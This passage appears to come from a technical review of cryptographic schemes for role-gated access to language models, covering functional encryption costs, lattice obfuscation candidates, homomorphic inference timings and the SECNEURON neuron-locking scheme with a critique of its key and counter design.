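**Allocation across machines.** The owner can divide a matrix's rows between machines so that no likely group of colluders has enough rows to recover the input. Trivedi suggests setting the limit per operator instead of per machine, since a company should be expected to combine the data from its machines. For example, three companies that each take a third of the rows can compute the whole matrix. No two of them can recover the input, but all three together always can because they hold every row.

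Trivedi also suggests marking each machine's keys, so that a leaked hidden state can be traced to the machines that exposed it. The review puts the combined overhead of allocation, noise and marking at about 1.3 times that of the unprotected scheme, compared with a factor of 10,000 for stronger schemes that are provably safe against all coalitions. That comparison is misleading here because even the stronger schemes would return the permitted sums, which would still let the colluders solve the equations.

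None of these remedies separates the roles, because a hidden state mixes everything in the prompt, including what the clerk may and may not see.

### Keys and ciphertexts at the size of a model

Trivedi calculates sizes for the lattice scheme with n = 1,024 unknowns in the learning-with-errors problem and q = 2³². The security proof requires a key to have at least m = 4n·log₂q = 131,072 entries. At 4 bytes each, that is 512 KiB per key, whatever the length of the vector.

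The review then counts 4,096 keys for each of 2,048 token positions in an attention layer, or 8.4 million keys and 4 TiB. One set of keys for all positions would take only 2 GiB. Trivedi warns that reusing keys would let a machine recover hidden states sooner. That does not seem right for the scheme as described, because each new hidden state adds 4,096 unknowns along with its equations. Recovery depends on how many different rows the machine has keys for. Separate keys for each position would not help anyway unless each position also had its own public key, since otherwise every key would work at every position.

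The 2 GiB covers one square matrix. A layer needs three of these to make Q, K and V, and a fourth to combine the heads. If the feedforward part has the usual inner width of four times the hidden state, the layer has 36,864 rows in all, so its keys take 18 GiB. The keys for a 32-layer model take 576 GiB. They also give the owner very little secrecy, because they are keys for complete matrices.

The ciphertext for one hidden state takes 528 KiB, 33 times the unencrypted size. Its 4,096 encrypted numbers share the long part c₀, which has 131,072 entries, and each number adds one entry to c₁, with 4 bytes per entry. A record of 1,000 tokens would take about 516 MiB at each layer boundary. The review gives a larger figure of about 32 MB for each hidden state, 2,000 times the unencrypted size, because its formula allows 8 KiB for every encrypted number instead of counting c₀ once.

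Real parameters would have to be larger. Trivedi points out that the proof also limits how small the entries of Z can be, which at n = 1,024 requires q to be at least about 2⁸¹. The last column of the table uses that value in the same formulas. If the errors stay the same size, a larger q also makes learning with errors easier to solve, so n would have to grow too. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé did not publish concrete parameters, so all of these figures are best read as lower limits.

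| For vectors of 4,096 numbers | Diffie-Hellman scheme of 2015, 256-bit curve | Lattice scheme, q = 2³² | Lattice scheme, q = 2⁸¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 32 bytes | 512 KiB | 3.2 MiB |
| Keys for a square matrix | 128 KiB | 2 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| The same, issued separately for 2,048 positions | 256 MiB | 4 TiB | 26 TiB |
| Ciphertext of one hidden state | 128 KiB | 528 KiB | 3.2 MiB |

The Diffie-Hellman scheme is far more compact, but it decrypts more slowly and a large quantum computer would break it. With q = 2³², the lattice scheme needs about 135,000 ordinary multiplications for each weighted sum, 33 times as many as without encryption. The whole matrix takes 554 million, which a processor core can do in about a second. The difficulty is keeping 2 GiB of keys in memory and reading all of them for every token.

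Using structured lattices would shrink the keys. Trivedi estimates that a scheme based on Ring-LWE would reduce them from 4 TiB to about 41 GiB, but Anthropic's quantum result lowered confidence in the security of structured lattices.

### What people have run

In the best-known experiments, from 2018, Edouard Dufour-Sans, Romain Gay and David Pointcheval built a quadratic scheme and used it to classify encrypted images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The network computed weighted sums of the pixels, squared them, and took weighted sums of the squares to get a score for each digit. Each score is quadratic in the pixels, so ten keys, one per digit, were enough. The network classified about 97.5% of the digits correctly, and encryption and decryption each took a few seconds.

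The holder of those keys sees ten scores, not just the winning digit. In 2019, Théo Ryffel, Pointcheval and colleagues studied what else such scores reveal, using digits printed in two fonts. An attacker could tell the font from the scores, although the network was only meant to name the digit. The researchers reduced this leak by training the network against a simulated attacker, with little loss of accuracy. A billing company that receives scores for procedure codes could similarly learn things about the patient that the codes don't show.

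In 2020, Abdalla and colleagues found only a few convincing practical applications of functional encryption, including work of this kind and the comparison of fingerprints and other biometric data. Language models have done little to change that. Trivedi's 2026 review says that research prototypes of the lattice inner-product scheme exist but nobody has validated it at the size of a transformer, and that computing attention with multi-client schemes is at an even earlier stage. In the review's own timing test, encryption slowed a small matrix product by a factor of 103 to 246. The test used unoptimised Python, a lattice dimension of 10 instead of about a thousand, and an unencrypted baseline of a few microseconds, so it is almost no guide to the slowdown in a real model. The review also lists an overhead of 100 to 1,000 times for split-layer inference, but no full-scale measurement supports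 that figure.

The efficient schemes look more useful for computing on a language model's output than for running the model itself. The hospital could run a model on its own server to turn each clinical note into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 numbers that summarises the text, and encrypt the embedding instead of the note. The billing company would get 20 keys, one for each procedure code, and each key would return one score.

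With the Diffie-Hellman scheme, each encrypted embedding takes 24 KiB and each key 32 bytes. Assuming a microsecond per group multiplication, as before, computing all 20 scores for a note takes about 30 milliseconds. Twenty scores give far too few equations to solve for the embedding's 768 coordinates. Encrypting the scores directly would be simpler, but insurers add codes, and a key for a new code would also work on the encrypted embeddings the company already stores.

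Encrypted search is another candidate, since a search engine can rank notes by the inner product of each note's embedding with the question's embedding. The authority would issue a key for each question, and the key does not have to hide the question because the person searching already knows it. At the same speed, scoring 10,000 notes takes about 13 seconds on one core, and scoring a million takes about 21 minutes.

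If an outside server runs the search and the question must stay hidden from it, the hospital needs a function-hiding scheme, such as the one in *Function-Hiding Inner Product Encryption* (Bishop, Jain and Kowalczyk, 2015). These schemes use at least one pairing per number, so searching the same 10,000 notes would take over an hour at half a millisecond per pairing.

Search reaches the limit on keys much sooner than billing does. After 768 sufficiently different questions, a clerk who uses the plain Diffie-Hellman scheme can solve for the master secret and recover every embedding, including those of psychiatric notes. With an attribute-based scheme, the clerk could recover only the embeddings that billing staff may search. The hospital would have to keep a combined count of questions from everyone in the same role, and re-encrypt the embeddings under a new public key before the count reached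 768.

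## What would it take to run a whole language model under functional encryption?

A functional key for a whole role-gated function has to turn an encrypted record and question into finished text without revealing any hidden state. Cryptographers have known since 2010 how to build a key for any function. Their constructions treat the function as a Boolean circuit, so the resources they need depend on how many gates it takes to express a language model.

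### The model as a circuit

A small model with one billion weights, each rounded to 8 bits, needs about 5 × 10¹¹ AND, OR and XOR gates per token. For every token, the model multiplies each weight by a number from a hidden state and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 320 gates, and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes another 160. Softmax and the other non-linear steps add comparatively little, because there are far fewer of them.

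A circuit does the same work on every input, so when the billing clerk asks what the psychiatrist wrote, the clerk's computer has to evaluate every gate of the model before it gets ⊥. The authority also has to fix the maximum answer length when it makes the key. With a key for 200-token answers, the computer runs the model 200 times even if the answer is "yes".

Sahai and Seyalioglu's 2010 one-key scheme puts a garbled circuit for the function into every ciphertext. With standard garbling, XOR gates take up no space and each AND gate takes 32 bytes. The model needs about 150 billion AND gates for each token it processes, so each ciphertext would contain about 5 terabytes per token.

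### One key for any function

Goldwasser and colleagues removed the model from the ciphertext. In their scheme, the key holder runs the model under fully homomorphic encryption, and the ciphertext contains only a small garbled circuit that decrypts the result. Giving the holder the homomorphic secret key instead would let them decrypt the record as well as the answer. Li's University of Toronto lecture notes, *Functional Encryption and iO* (2025), describe the construction.

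As in the 2010 scheme, each input bit of the garbled circuit has a label for 0 and a label for 1, and someone with one label per position can run the circuit only on the input those labels represent. Goldwasser and colleagues encrypt the labels with a form of attribute-based encryption in which each ciphertext contains public data and two messages. A key for a yes-or-no function lets its holder decrypt the first message if the function returns 0 on the public data and the second if it returns 1, but never both.

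1. **Setup.** The authority sets up one such attribute-based scheme for each bit of a homomorphic ciphertext.
2. **Encrypt x.** The sender makes a fresh homomorphic key pair, encrypts x to get c, and garbles the circuit that decrypts with the fresh secret key. The sender then locks the two labels for each position, with c as the public data.
3. **Make a key for f.** Running f homomorphically on c gives d, an encryption of f(x). For each position i, the authority issues an attribute-based key for the function that computes bit i of d from c.
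4. **Decrypt.** Each key releases the label that matches one bit of d. The holder puts these labels into the garbled circuit, which decrypts d and outputs f(x).

Suppose c is 11 and the clerk's d is 01 (real ciphertexts have thousands or millions of bits). The clerk gets the label for 0 at position 1 and the label for 1 at position 2, so the garbled circuit decrypts 01 and outputs the answer. To read the record, the clerk would have to decrypt 11, but the label for 1 at position 1 is still locked.

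Each position needs its own attribute-based scheme. Li's notes use one scheme for all positions, presumably to keep the notation short. Taken literally, that would be insecure. The key for position 2 returns 1, so it would also release the label for 1 at position 1, and the clerk could then decrypt 11.

Someone who pools two functional keys can also obtain both labels at a position, as in the 2010 scheme. The newer scheme is therefore safe for only one key, or for a number of keys fixed in advance if the authority adds the method of Gorbunov and colleagues.

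Goldwasser and colleagues proved the scheme secure assuming only that the learning with errors problem is hard. They call it succinct because the size of the ciphertext depends on the depth of the circuit for f (the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output), not on the number of gates. The ciphertext also grows with the length of the answer, because a garbled circuit can safely decrypt only one result.

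### Why the key holder has to run the model twice

The attribute-based layer is where most of the cost arises. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) explains the 2014 scheme on which most recent constructions build. Every wire in the circuit has a public matrix B. If the wire carries the bit m, the holder has an encoding of it,

c = s(B − mG) + e

where s is secret, G is a fixed public matrix and e is a small error. To multiply the bits on wires a and b, the holder computes

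c_out = m_b · c_a + c_b · G⁻¹(B_a)

where G⁻¹ splits the entries of a matrix into small digits, which keeps the errors from growing too fast. The result is an encoding of the product under a new public matrix.

For an example with single numbers, let G = 1, leave out the errors and work modulo 101. Let s = 3, B_a = 7 and B_b = 11, and let both bits be 1. The encodings are 3·(7 − 1) = 18 and 3·(11 − 1) = 30. The holder computes 18 + 30·7 = 228, which is 26 modulo 101. The rule gives the same result, since the new public number is 11·7 = 77 and 3·(77 − 1) = 228. If the bit on wire a were 0, the result would be 3·77 = 231, which is 29 modulo 101. The authority can make a key that works with 29 but not with 26, so the key opens a label only if the circuit outputs 0. In a real scheme, the errors stop the holder from working out s and using it to turn one value into the other.

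The multiplication formula contains the bit m_b, so the holder has to know the bits on the wires. To get them, the holder first runs the homomorphic computation in the ordinary way, and then repeats it gate by gate on the encodings. The whole scheme therefore takes at least as long as homomorphic inference.

The encodings are also large. With 1,024 unknowns and a 32-bit modulus, each has 32,768 entries and takes 128 KiB, and the ciphertext needs one for every bit of c. A patient record of 4,000 characters has 32,000 bits, so even if c were no longer than the record, its encodings would take about 4 gigabytes. A language model would need a much larger modulus, because the errors grow with every level of the circuit.

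### How query tokens work

To hide the model as well, the owner could encrypt the model M as data and, for each permitted query q, issue a functional key that computes M(q). But this requires a new functional key for every query, and the scheme is safe for only one key. The key also does not hide q.

Goldwasser and colleagues get by with a single functional key. The owner encrypts M with an ordinary secret key k and calls the result E. The one functional key is for this function, which takes k and q as its input:

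1. Decrypt E with k to get M.
2. Output M(q).

The owner can give this key to anyone, because E is unreadable without k. A query token is an encryption of the pair (k, q). Only the owner can make a working token, because only the owner knows k. The scheme allows any number of ciphertexts, so the owner can make as many tokens as needed. For the hospital assistant, the owner would encrypt (k, q, D), where D is the patient's record.

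In theory, a token takes little work to make because its size doesn't depend on the number of gates in the model. At the sizes above, though, the encodings of one 4,000-character record take up 4 gigabytes, four times as much as the model. Making them with unstructured lattices takes about 10¹² multiplications, roughly as many as running the model on the record. Structured lattices would greatly reduce this work, but at present the hospital would do less work by answering the question itself.

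### Unlimited keys through obfuscation

*Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) removed the limit on the number of keys. Its functional key for f is an obfuscated program that contains a decryption key. The authority publishes two ordinary public keys, and the sender encrypts x under both and attaches a proof that the two ciphertexts contain the same x. The program checks the proof, decrypts the first ciphertext and outputs f(x).

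The second ciphertext is there for the security proof. Indistinguishability obfuscation promises only that two programs with the same behaviour look alike, which is not a promise to hide a decryption key. Suppose f(x₀) = f(x₁), as the security game requires, and both ciphertexts contain x₀. The proof changes them in three steps:

1. Replace x₀ with x₁ in the second ciphertext. Nobody notices, because the program contains only the first decryption key. (The attached proof is now false, and the security argument supplies a fake that nobody can tell from a real one.)
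2. Replace the program with one that decrypts the second ciphertext instead. The two programs behave identically, since f(x₀) = f(x₁) here and the two halves agree in every honest ciphertext. Obfuscation therefore hides the change.
3. Replace x₀ with x₁ in the first ciphertext. No program now contains the key that would open it.

Both ciphertexts now contain x₁, and the attacker could not detect a change at any step. Step 2 works for any number of programs, so if the clerk, the researcher and the physician pool their keys, they learn only what each key returns.

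Garg and colleagues obfuscate only a shallow circuit, so the obfuscated program does not need to contain the language model. The holder does the rest of the computation under fully homomorphic encryption. The circuit checks that the holder ran the right computation, then decrypts the result. This route therefore also requires homomorphic inference, plus a proof that the inference was correct.

For the shallow circuit, Garg and colleagues relied on multilinear maps, which extend pairings to products of many hidden numbers. Other researchers later broke assumptions about the leading candidates for such maps. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai were the first to build indistinguishability obfuscation from problems that cryptographers had studied for years. The journal version of their work, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, appeared in 2026 and uses four of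 them:

- **Learning with errors.**
- **Learning parity with noise**, in which most of the published equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator**, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.
- **The decision linear problem**, a relative of the Diffie-Hellman problem for groups with pairings.

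Obfuscation requires these problems to be hard even for attackers who have considerably more than polynomial time, while functional encryption with unlimited keys needs only the usual assumption that they are hard for polynomial-time attackers. Later versions need fewer assumptions but still use pairings, so a large quantum computer would break them.

These schemes have never run on anything useful. Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) puts their running time at over λ¹⁰ operations. With λ = 100, that is 10²⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on a processor core that does a billion a second. He attributes this to the schemes nesting several layers of encryption and repeating the whole process for each bit of the input. In a later post, he says a full estimate would exceed the lifetime of the universe. In his optimistic case, researchers remove the bottlenecks one at a time until a run takes a day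 on a powerful graphics processor (GPU).

### Replacing the pairings with lattices

Cryptographers have been trying to build obfuscation from lattices alone, which would protect it against quantum computers. Most candidates encrypt the program homomorphically, so that anyone can compute an encryption of its output, and publish a hint that should let anyone decrypt this output and nothing else. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) uses the name "LWE-with-hints" for the assumptions behind these schemes, which are that learning with errors (LWE) stays hard even for someone who has the hint.

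That is risky to assume, because a badly designed hint can leak the errors. Hsieh and colleagues list what has happened to the earlier assumptions, and the table adds the newer ones.

| Assumption | Main use | Known problems |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | Obfuscation | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom samples | Obfuscation | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | Obfuscation | Direct attack |
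| Private-coin evasive LWE | Obfuscating pseudorandom functions (2024); Diamond iO (2025) | Counterexamples |
| Circular security with random opening | Obfuscation by Hsieh and colleagues (2025) | None known at publication |
| Equivocal LWE | Obfuscation by Cini and colleagues (2025) | None known at publication |
| All-product LWE | Diamond iO (2025) | None known at publication |

A direct attack breaks the assumption as stated, while a counterexample is a specially chosen case in which the assumption fails. Schemes that avoid that case may still be secure, but their proofs need a narrower assumption.

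Evasive LWE is, roughly, the assumption that an attacker who receives certain short matrices can do nothing better with them than multiply in the obvious way. *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications* (Branco, Döttling and colleagues, 2024) uses it to obfuscate functions whose outputs look random, then achieves general obfuscation either by adding pairings or by working in an idealised model similar to the random oracle model. A year later, Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples to the private-coin version of evasive LWE, in which the attacker does not see the random choices behind the matrices.

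Hsieh and colleagues designed their hint to be random on its own. It satisfies its equation exactly, so using it in the natural way reveals nothing about the errors. In *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) also make their hints as random as possible. They base part of their proof on NTRU, a lattice problem from the 1990s, and identify where attackers should look for weaknesses in the new part.

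In November 2025, Li's notes listed building obfuscation from plain learning with errors as an outstanding open problem. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) narrowed the problem in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*. They showed that, assuming learning with errors, a suitable way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions would be enough. Their May 2026 revision still describes every lattice candidate as resting on new assumptions, many of them broken. An owner who issued keys using one of these candidates would take a much larger risk than with the one-key scheme.

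### Diamond iO and the Machina iO project

The Machina iO team at the Ethereum Foundation is making the most active effort to get obfuscation running. *Diamond iO* (2025), by Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, describes the team's scheme. It uses matrix products where earlier ways of turning functional encryption into obfuscation call the encryption algorithm again for each bit of the input.

The scheme decrypts using the multiplication formula above, which needs only one of the two bits in readable form. The evaluator knows the bits of the homomorphic ciphertext, so the homomorphic secret key can stay encoded. Multiplying the two gives an encoding of the decrypted result, and a final step reveals that result only if the evaluator ran the right circuit. This is secure only if the outputs look random, so general programs need further steps.

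Suegami and colleagues estimate in their June 2026 revision that the new transformation is at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than the old one and takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time. The rest is so slow that even if this step took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take at least 10²⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. In July, Buterin called Diamond iO's running time "planetary" but thought it might be only a few optimisations away from some uses, which seems optimistic given the designers' own figures.

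Existing software handles only tiny inputs. *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal, describes a toy implementation from 2025 that supports only a few input bits. To obfuscate general programs, the circuit must accept a proof that the homomorphic computation was correct, and lattice-based proofs are larger than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. The security proof also gets weaker by a factor of about 2ᴸ for an L-bit input. Larger parameters would compensate, but the team plans to ignore this loss until it builds a production system.

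*Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap from PSE, the foundation's privacy research group, targets at least 64 input bits, or eight characters of text, for the third quarter of 2026. Before that, the team planned to build noise refreshing, which resets the errors so that the parameters need not grow with input length. It had originally scheduled an implementation that scales this way for November 2025. The team planned to start work on checking proofs inside the obfuscated program in the fourth quarter of 2026 and continue into 2027. The roadmap lists the project as 10% complete.

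In May 2026 PSE also announced a four-part series on "circuit-specific decryption keys" for homomorphic encryption. Such a key decrypts a ciphertext only if the ciphertext came from running a particular circuit, which is what a functional key does. These keys may be more useful to a hospital than full obfuscation, since the authority can leave the circuit public and protect only the data.

A separate line of research gives up on security proofs of this kind. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes local mixing, which rewrites a circuit with reversible gates, adds junk gates and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different but equivalent ones. Its designers follow the approach used for hash functions, which people trust after years of failed attacks. Local mixing is too new to have that record, and Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet". In the same August post, he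 wrote that Diamond iO was still too slow to run.

### What homomorphic inference costs now

Since the key holder must first run the model homomorphically, current systems for private inference give a lower bound on the running time. THOR, a 2024 system by Jungho Moon and colleagues, takes about ten minutes to run BERT-base on 128 tokens with one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The same GPU takes a few milliseconds without encryption. BERT-base is a 2018 model with about 110 million weights that processes text but does not generate it. Trivedi likewise estimates the overhead of encrypted inference for a small encoder at about five orders of magnitude over plaintext.

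The newer MOAI takes about half as long as THOR, mostly because it arranges numbers differently inside ciphertexts. In 2025, Craig Gentry and Yongwoo Lee proposed a homomorphic scheme designed for matrices. It reduces the product of two encrypted matrices to four matrix products on parts of the ciphertexts, which GPUs compute quickly. However, Das and colleagues found that the non-linear steps take most of the time in private inference, so faster matrix products can remove only part of the total time.

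Attention is also a problem for long texts, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transformer with a 12-layer Mamba-2 model, which passes a running summary from token to token, so its running time grows in proportion to the length. FESC processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU, or about 2.3 seconds per token, and in 36 minutes on four.

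A functional key holder could not use this system as it stands, because Zhu and colleagues compute the non-linear steps by secure multi-party computation, and a key holder who decrypts offline has no second party to compute with. The non-linear steps would also have to run homomorphically, as in THOR and MOAI, usually by replacing each non-linear function with a polynomial.

### An estimate for one token

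No one has timed a language model under general functional encryption. The rough estimate below is for one token of the billion-weight model in the one-key scheme of Goldwasser and colleagues.

THOR's ten minutes cover 128 tokens and 110 million weights, or about 14 billion multiplications. At the same rate, one token of the larger model takes about 45 seconds of homomorphic computation. The attribute-based layer must then repeat this computation gate by gate. Suppose the GPU does 10¹² operations on 32-bit numbers per second and that each operation takes 1,000 gates on average. (A multiplication takes about 6,000 gates and an addition 160.)

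The speed per gate comes from a 2017 benchmark that the Machina iO team cites. Evaluating a tree of NAND gates over 128 encoded bits took 643 milliseconds, or about 5 milliseconds per gate. A larger tree over 1,024 bits took 9,411 milliseconds, or about 9 milliseconds per gate.

| Step | Calculation | Estimate per token |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model unencrypted | 10⁹ multiplications on a GPU | about 0.5 milliseconds |
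| Run it homomorphically | THOR's time, scaled by the number of multiplications | 45 seconds |
| Write that run as gates | 45 s × 10¹² operations × 1,000 gates | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ gates |
| Evaluate the gates on encodings | 5 milliseconds each | 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 7 million years |

Running the model under functional encryption would be nearly 18 orders of magnitude slower than unencrypted inference. Homomorphic encryption accounts for about 5 of those orders and the attribute-based layer for about 13. If a future scheme could hide the record without homomorphic encryption, the attribute-based layer would only have to evaluate the model's own 5 × 10¹¹ gates, but that would still take about 80 years per token.

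Some of this gap would be easy to close. The gates within each level can run in parallel, and modern hardware and software are much faster than those used in the 2017 benchmark. With 10,000 machines, each a thousand times as fast as the one in the benchmark, a token would take about 260 days. Replacing Boolean gates with arithmetic on whole numbers would probably cut the time by several more orders of magnitude, and Machina iO is working on some of the techniques this requires.

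Other assumptions in the estimate are too favourable. The benchmark circuits were 7 and 10 gates deep, and the time per gate nearly doubled from the shallower to the deeper. The billion-weight model is probably more than 10,000 gates deep even before the homomorphic layer multiplies that depth. Without noise refreshing, the modulus would need extra bits for every level, which would make the encodings larger and each gate slower. The estimate also covers only one token, whereas a 1,000-token patient record with a 200-token answer requires processing about 1,200 tokens.

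## What does encrypting parts of the model under role policies achieve?

Running a whole model under functional encryption would take millions of years per token, but encrypting its weights with ordinary encryption takes minutes. The owner can encrypt the weights in groups, publish one file, and give each role the keys to the groups it may use. A billing company could then decrypt its share of the model and run it at full speed, but it would hold those weights in readable form.

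### How a policy locks a key

Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters gave the first construction of attribute-based encryption with the policy in the ciphertext, in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*. They write a policy as a tree with attributes at the leaves. Each branching point requires a minimum number of its branches to hold. With two branches, AND requires both and OR requires at least one.

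One example policy is (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True). The real scheme keeps the numbers below in the exponents of a pairing group, where nobody can read them.

1. The authority has a secret α = 7. The sender picks a random s = 10 and hides the message behind the mask α·s = 70.
2. For the AND, the sender draws a random line that passes through s at x = 0, say 10 + 3x. The Hospital leaf gets the value at x = 1, which is 13, and the Licence leaf gets the value at x = 2, which is 16. (For an OR, both leaves would get 10.)
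3. The authority builds a random number r into each user's key. If r = 5 and the user has both attributes, the key and the ciphertext together give 5·13 = 65 and 5·16 = 80. The line through these points has the value 2·65 − 80 = 50 at x = 0, which is r·s.
4. Another part of the key gives (α + r)·s = 120. Subtracting 50 leaves the mask, 70, and the user can remove it.

If an unlicensed hospital clerk with r = 5 teams up with a licensed outsider with r = 4, the clerk gets 5·13 = 65 and the outsider gets 4·16 = 64. The line through these points equals 66 at x = 0. Subtracting 66 from the clerk's 120 gives 54, and subtracting it from the outsider's 110 gives 44, so the message stays hidden.

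Bethencourt and colleagues proved this secure only against attackers who treat the group as a black box. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Waters, 2008) replaced that restriction with specific hardness assumptions about pairings, but its proof covers only attackers who choose the target policy in advance. A large quantum computer would break both versions.

Each ciphertext in such a scheme encrypts a single group element. The implementation by Bethencourt and colleagues uses a group of about 2¹⁶⁰ elements, so one ciphertext can carry at most 20 bytes. A model with 6.7 billion 8-bit weights would need over 300 million ciphertexts, and encrypting it under the two-leaf policy would take about four months at the speeds they measured on a Pentium 4. In practice, the owner encrypts the weights with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, and uses the attribute-based scheme only to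 encrypt the short AES key.

The policy can also handle expiry dates. A user's key can store a number as a list of bits, and a small tree of ANDs and ORs can compare that number with a constant. The clerk's key could carry the date 30 June, and each new file could require an expiry date no earlier than the day it was encrypted. Each clerk then needs one key instead of a new one every month.

### One encrypted model for everyone

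*SECNEURON* applies this to the neurons in a model's feedforward layers. Its motivating example is a hospital that should get a model's diagnostic ability but not its ability to write code. The developer works through these steps:

1. **Score the neurons.** For each task t, the developer runs sample texts through the model and records the average activation I(t, n) of each neuron n. The neuron's score for the task is S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n), where the maximum is over all other tasks t′ and λ sets the size of the penalty.
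2. **Select.** The developer takes the highest-scoring neurons for each task until they make up a chosen share of the total score.
3. **Split the overlaps.** With the tasks Health and Code, this gives four separate sets: neurons selected for Health only, for Code only, for both, and for neither.
4. **Lock each set.** Each set gets its own random AES key, which the developer wraps under a policy. The Health-only key requires (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True). The key for shared neurons opens for anyone who may use Health or Code, and the key for the unselected neurons opens for anyone who may use any task.
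5. **Publish.** Everyone downloads the same file. Each user's software unwraps the keys that their attributes allow, decrypts those neurons and deletes the rest from the model.

The penalty matters because a neuron can be active on every domain. With λ = 1, a neuron with activation 0.9 on Health and 0.8 on Code scores 0.1 for Health. A neuron with 0.6 on Health and 0.1 on Code scores 0.5, so the developer selects it first. Locking this second neuron does more damage to Health relative to Code.

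The software also has to find out which key fits which neuron. It can try every key it has and check the decrypted weights, because a wrong key produces some implausibly large values in 16-bit weights and uniformly random-looking values in 8-bit weights. The researchers report that this check never failed. Alternatively, the developer can add an index of about 513 KB.

Encrypting OPT-6.7B, a model Meta released in 2022, with policies for five tasks took 137 seconds, about as long as encrypting it without any policies. The wrapped keys added 8.9 KB to a 6.4 GB download. Decryption took 45 seconds with the index and 167 seconds without it. To grant a user access to a new task, the developer generates a key in 6 milliseconds and sends 694 bytes, and the user does not have to download the model again.

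### What the experiments show

The researchers tested OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2 models with 6.7 to 30 billion weights. The tasks were datasets of medical questions, Enron emails, computer code, children's stories, scientific papers, and physics problems (labeled "Math"). Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

The paper's main claims are that accuracy falls below 25% on locked tasks and drops by less than 2% on permitted ones. Its results with five tasks are weaker. For each task, the table gives accuracy with every task open, and with that task locked while at least one other stays open.

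| Task | OPT-6.7B, open | OPT-6.7B, locked | Gemma-2-27B, open | Gemma-2-27B, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 47% | 26% | 54% | 22–28% |
| Email | 61% | 28–29% | 63% | 29% |
| Code | 72% | 25% | 82% | 37–51% |
| Math | 66% | not tested | 86% | 47% |
| Story | 56% | 22–24% | 60% | not tested |

Accuracy is above 25% in ten of the 15 locked results, and some permitted tasks lost about four percentage points. The researchers used one selection threshold for all tasks and say that separate thresholds would do better. Some accuracy always remains because any language model can guess common words, though a user with no keys gets 0%.

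Gemma's Code accuracy was 37% when Health, Email and Code were all locked. It rose to 51% when the researchers opened Email, because this also opened the neurons that Email shares with Code. Two customers who are both locked out of Code may therefore have quite different coding abilities, depending on which other tasks they are allowed to use.

The researchers argue that a model can be useless at a task well before its accuracy reaches zero. Given a prompt that could produce ransomware, the full Gemma-2-27B wrote working code, while the version with Code locked wrote nothing meaningful. On a public collection of malicious code, locking Code reduced accuracy from 59% to 15%. That is good evidence that this lock works, but the single ransomware prompt is weak evidence about the configurations in which Code accuracy stayed at 51%.

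They also tested whether locking a task protects its training data. With OPT-6.7B, they unlocked the Story task and locked the Email task, then tried to reconstruct personal details from the Enron emails. The success rate fell from about 30% to below 5%. In a similar test on scientific papers, an attacker trying to tell whether the model had trained on particular documents did no better than guessing.

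### What the proofs cover

The paper proves that someone without the right key learns nothing about the locked weights if both the attribute-based scheme and AES in counter mode are secure. It also proves that users who pool their keys cannot derive a key that none of them has, because the AES keys are independent random values.

Neither proof shows that a task depends on its locked neurons. The collusion proof assumes this as its "Task Controllability Principle", which requires every task to have a set of neurons, separate from those of all other tasks, whose removal pushes the task's accuracy below a chosen threshold. Experiments are needed to test whether a real model satisfies it. Users of the other four tasks could pool their keys to unlock everything except Health. With only Health locked, Health accuracy was 26% for OPT-6.7B and 28% for Gemma-2-27B, so these users would gain little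 on that task by colluding.

Two details of the published algorithms don't fit the proofs. One is that the algorithms generate a "64-bit AES key", while the evaluation gives the number of keys an attacker would have to search as 2¹²⁸. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Dworkin, 2023) specifies keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and its latest revision made no technical change to the 2001 algorithm (NIST, 2023), so there has never been a 64-bit version. The 64-bit figure is most likely a slip in the text. But if the software stretches 64 random bits into a longer key, 10,000 GPUs each trying a billion keys a second would need at most about three weeks per key.

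The other detail, how the algorithm sets its counter, could be worse. Counter mode encrypts the numbers n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and combines each result, called a mask, with 16 bytes of data by exclusive-or. It is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key. The published algorithm starts the counter at the neuron's index, so neuron 7 uses 7, 8, 9 and so on, while neuron 8 uses 8, 9, 10. If both neurons are in the same set, the second block of neuron 7 and the first block of neuron 8 have the same mask. Combining the two ciphertexts by exclusive-or cancels the mask and leaves the exclusive-or of the two blocks of weights.

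A neuron with 4,096 incoming 8-bit weights fills 256 blocks, so dozens of neurons or more could share a mask. Since trained weights cluster around zero, an attacker could probably work out the mask from that many overlaps. The paper's background section mentions a unique starting value, so the software may avoid the problem. If not, the developer can easily fix it by leaving a gap between the counters that is longer than a neuron. Anyone who builds this from the published algorithm should check for the problem first.

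### What a permitted user can still do

The encryption protects neurons from people who aren't permitted to have them. Once a permitted user's software has decrypted a neuron, the user can copy its weights, post them online or run them without the owner's software. Two users with different tasks can merge their files and use the model for both tasks, and a group whose permissions cover every task can rebuild the full model. The paper excludes these cases from its threat model and suggests adding trusted hardware.

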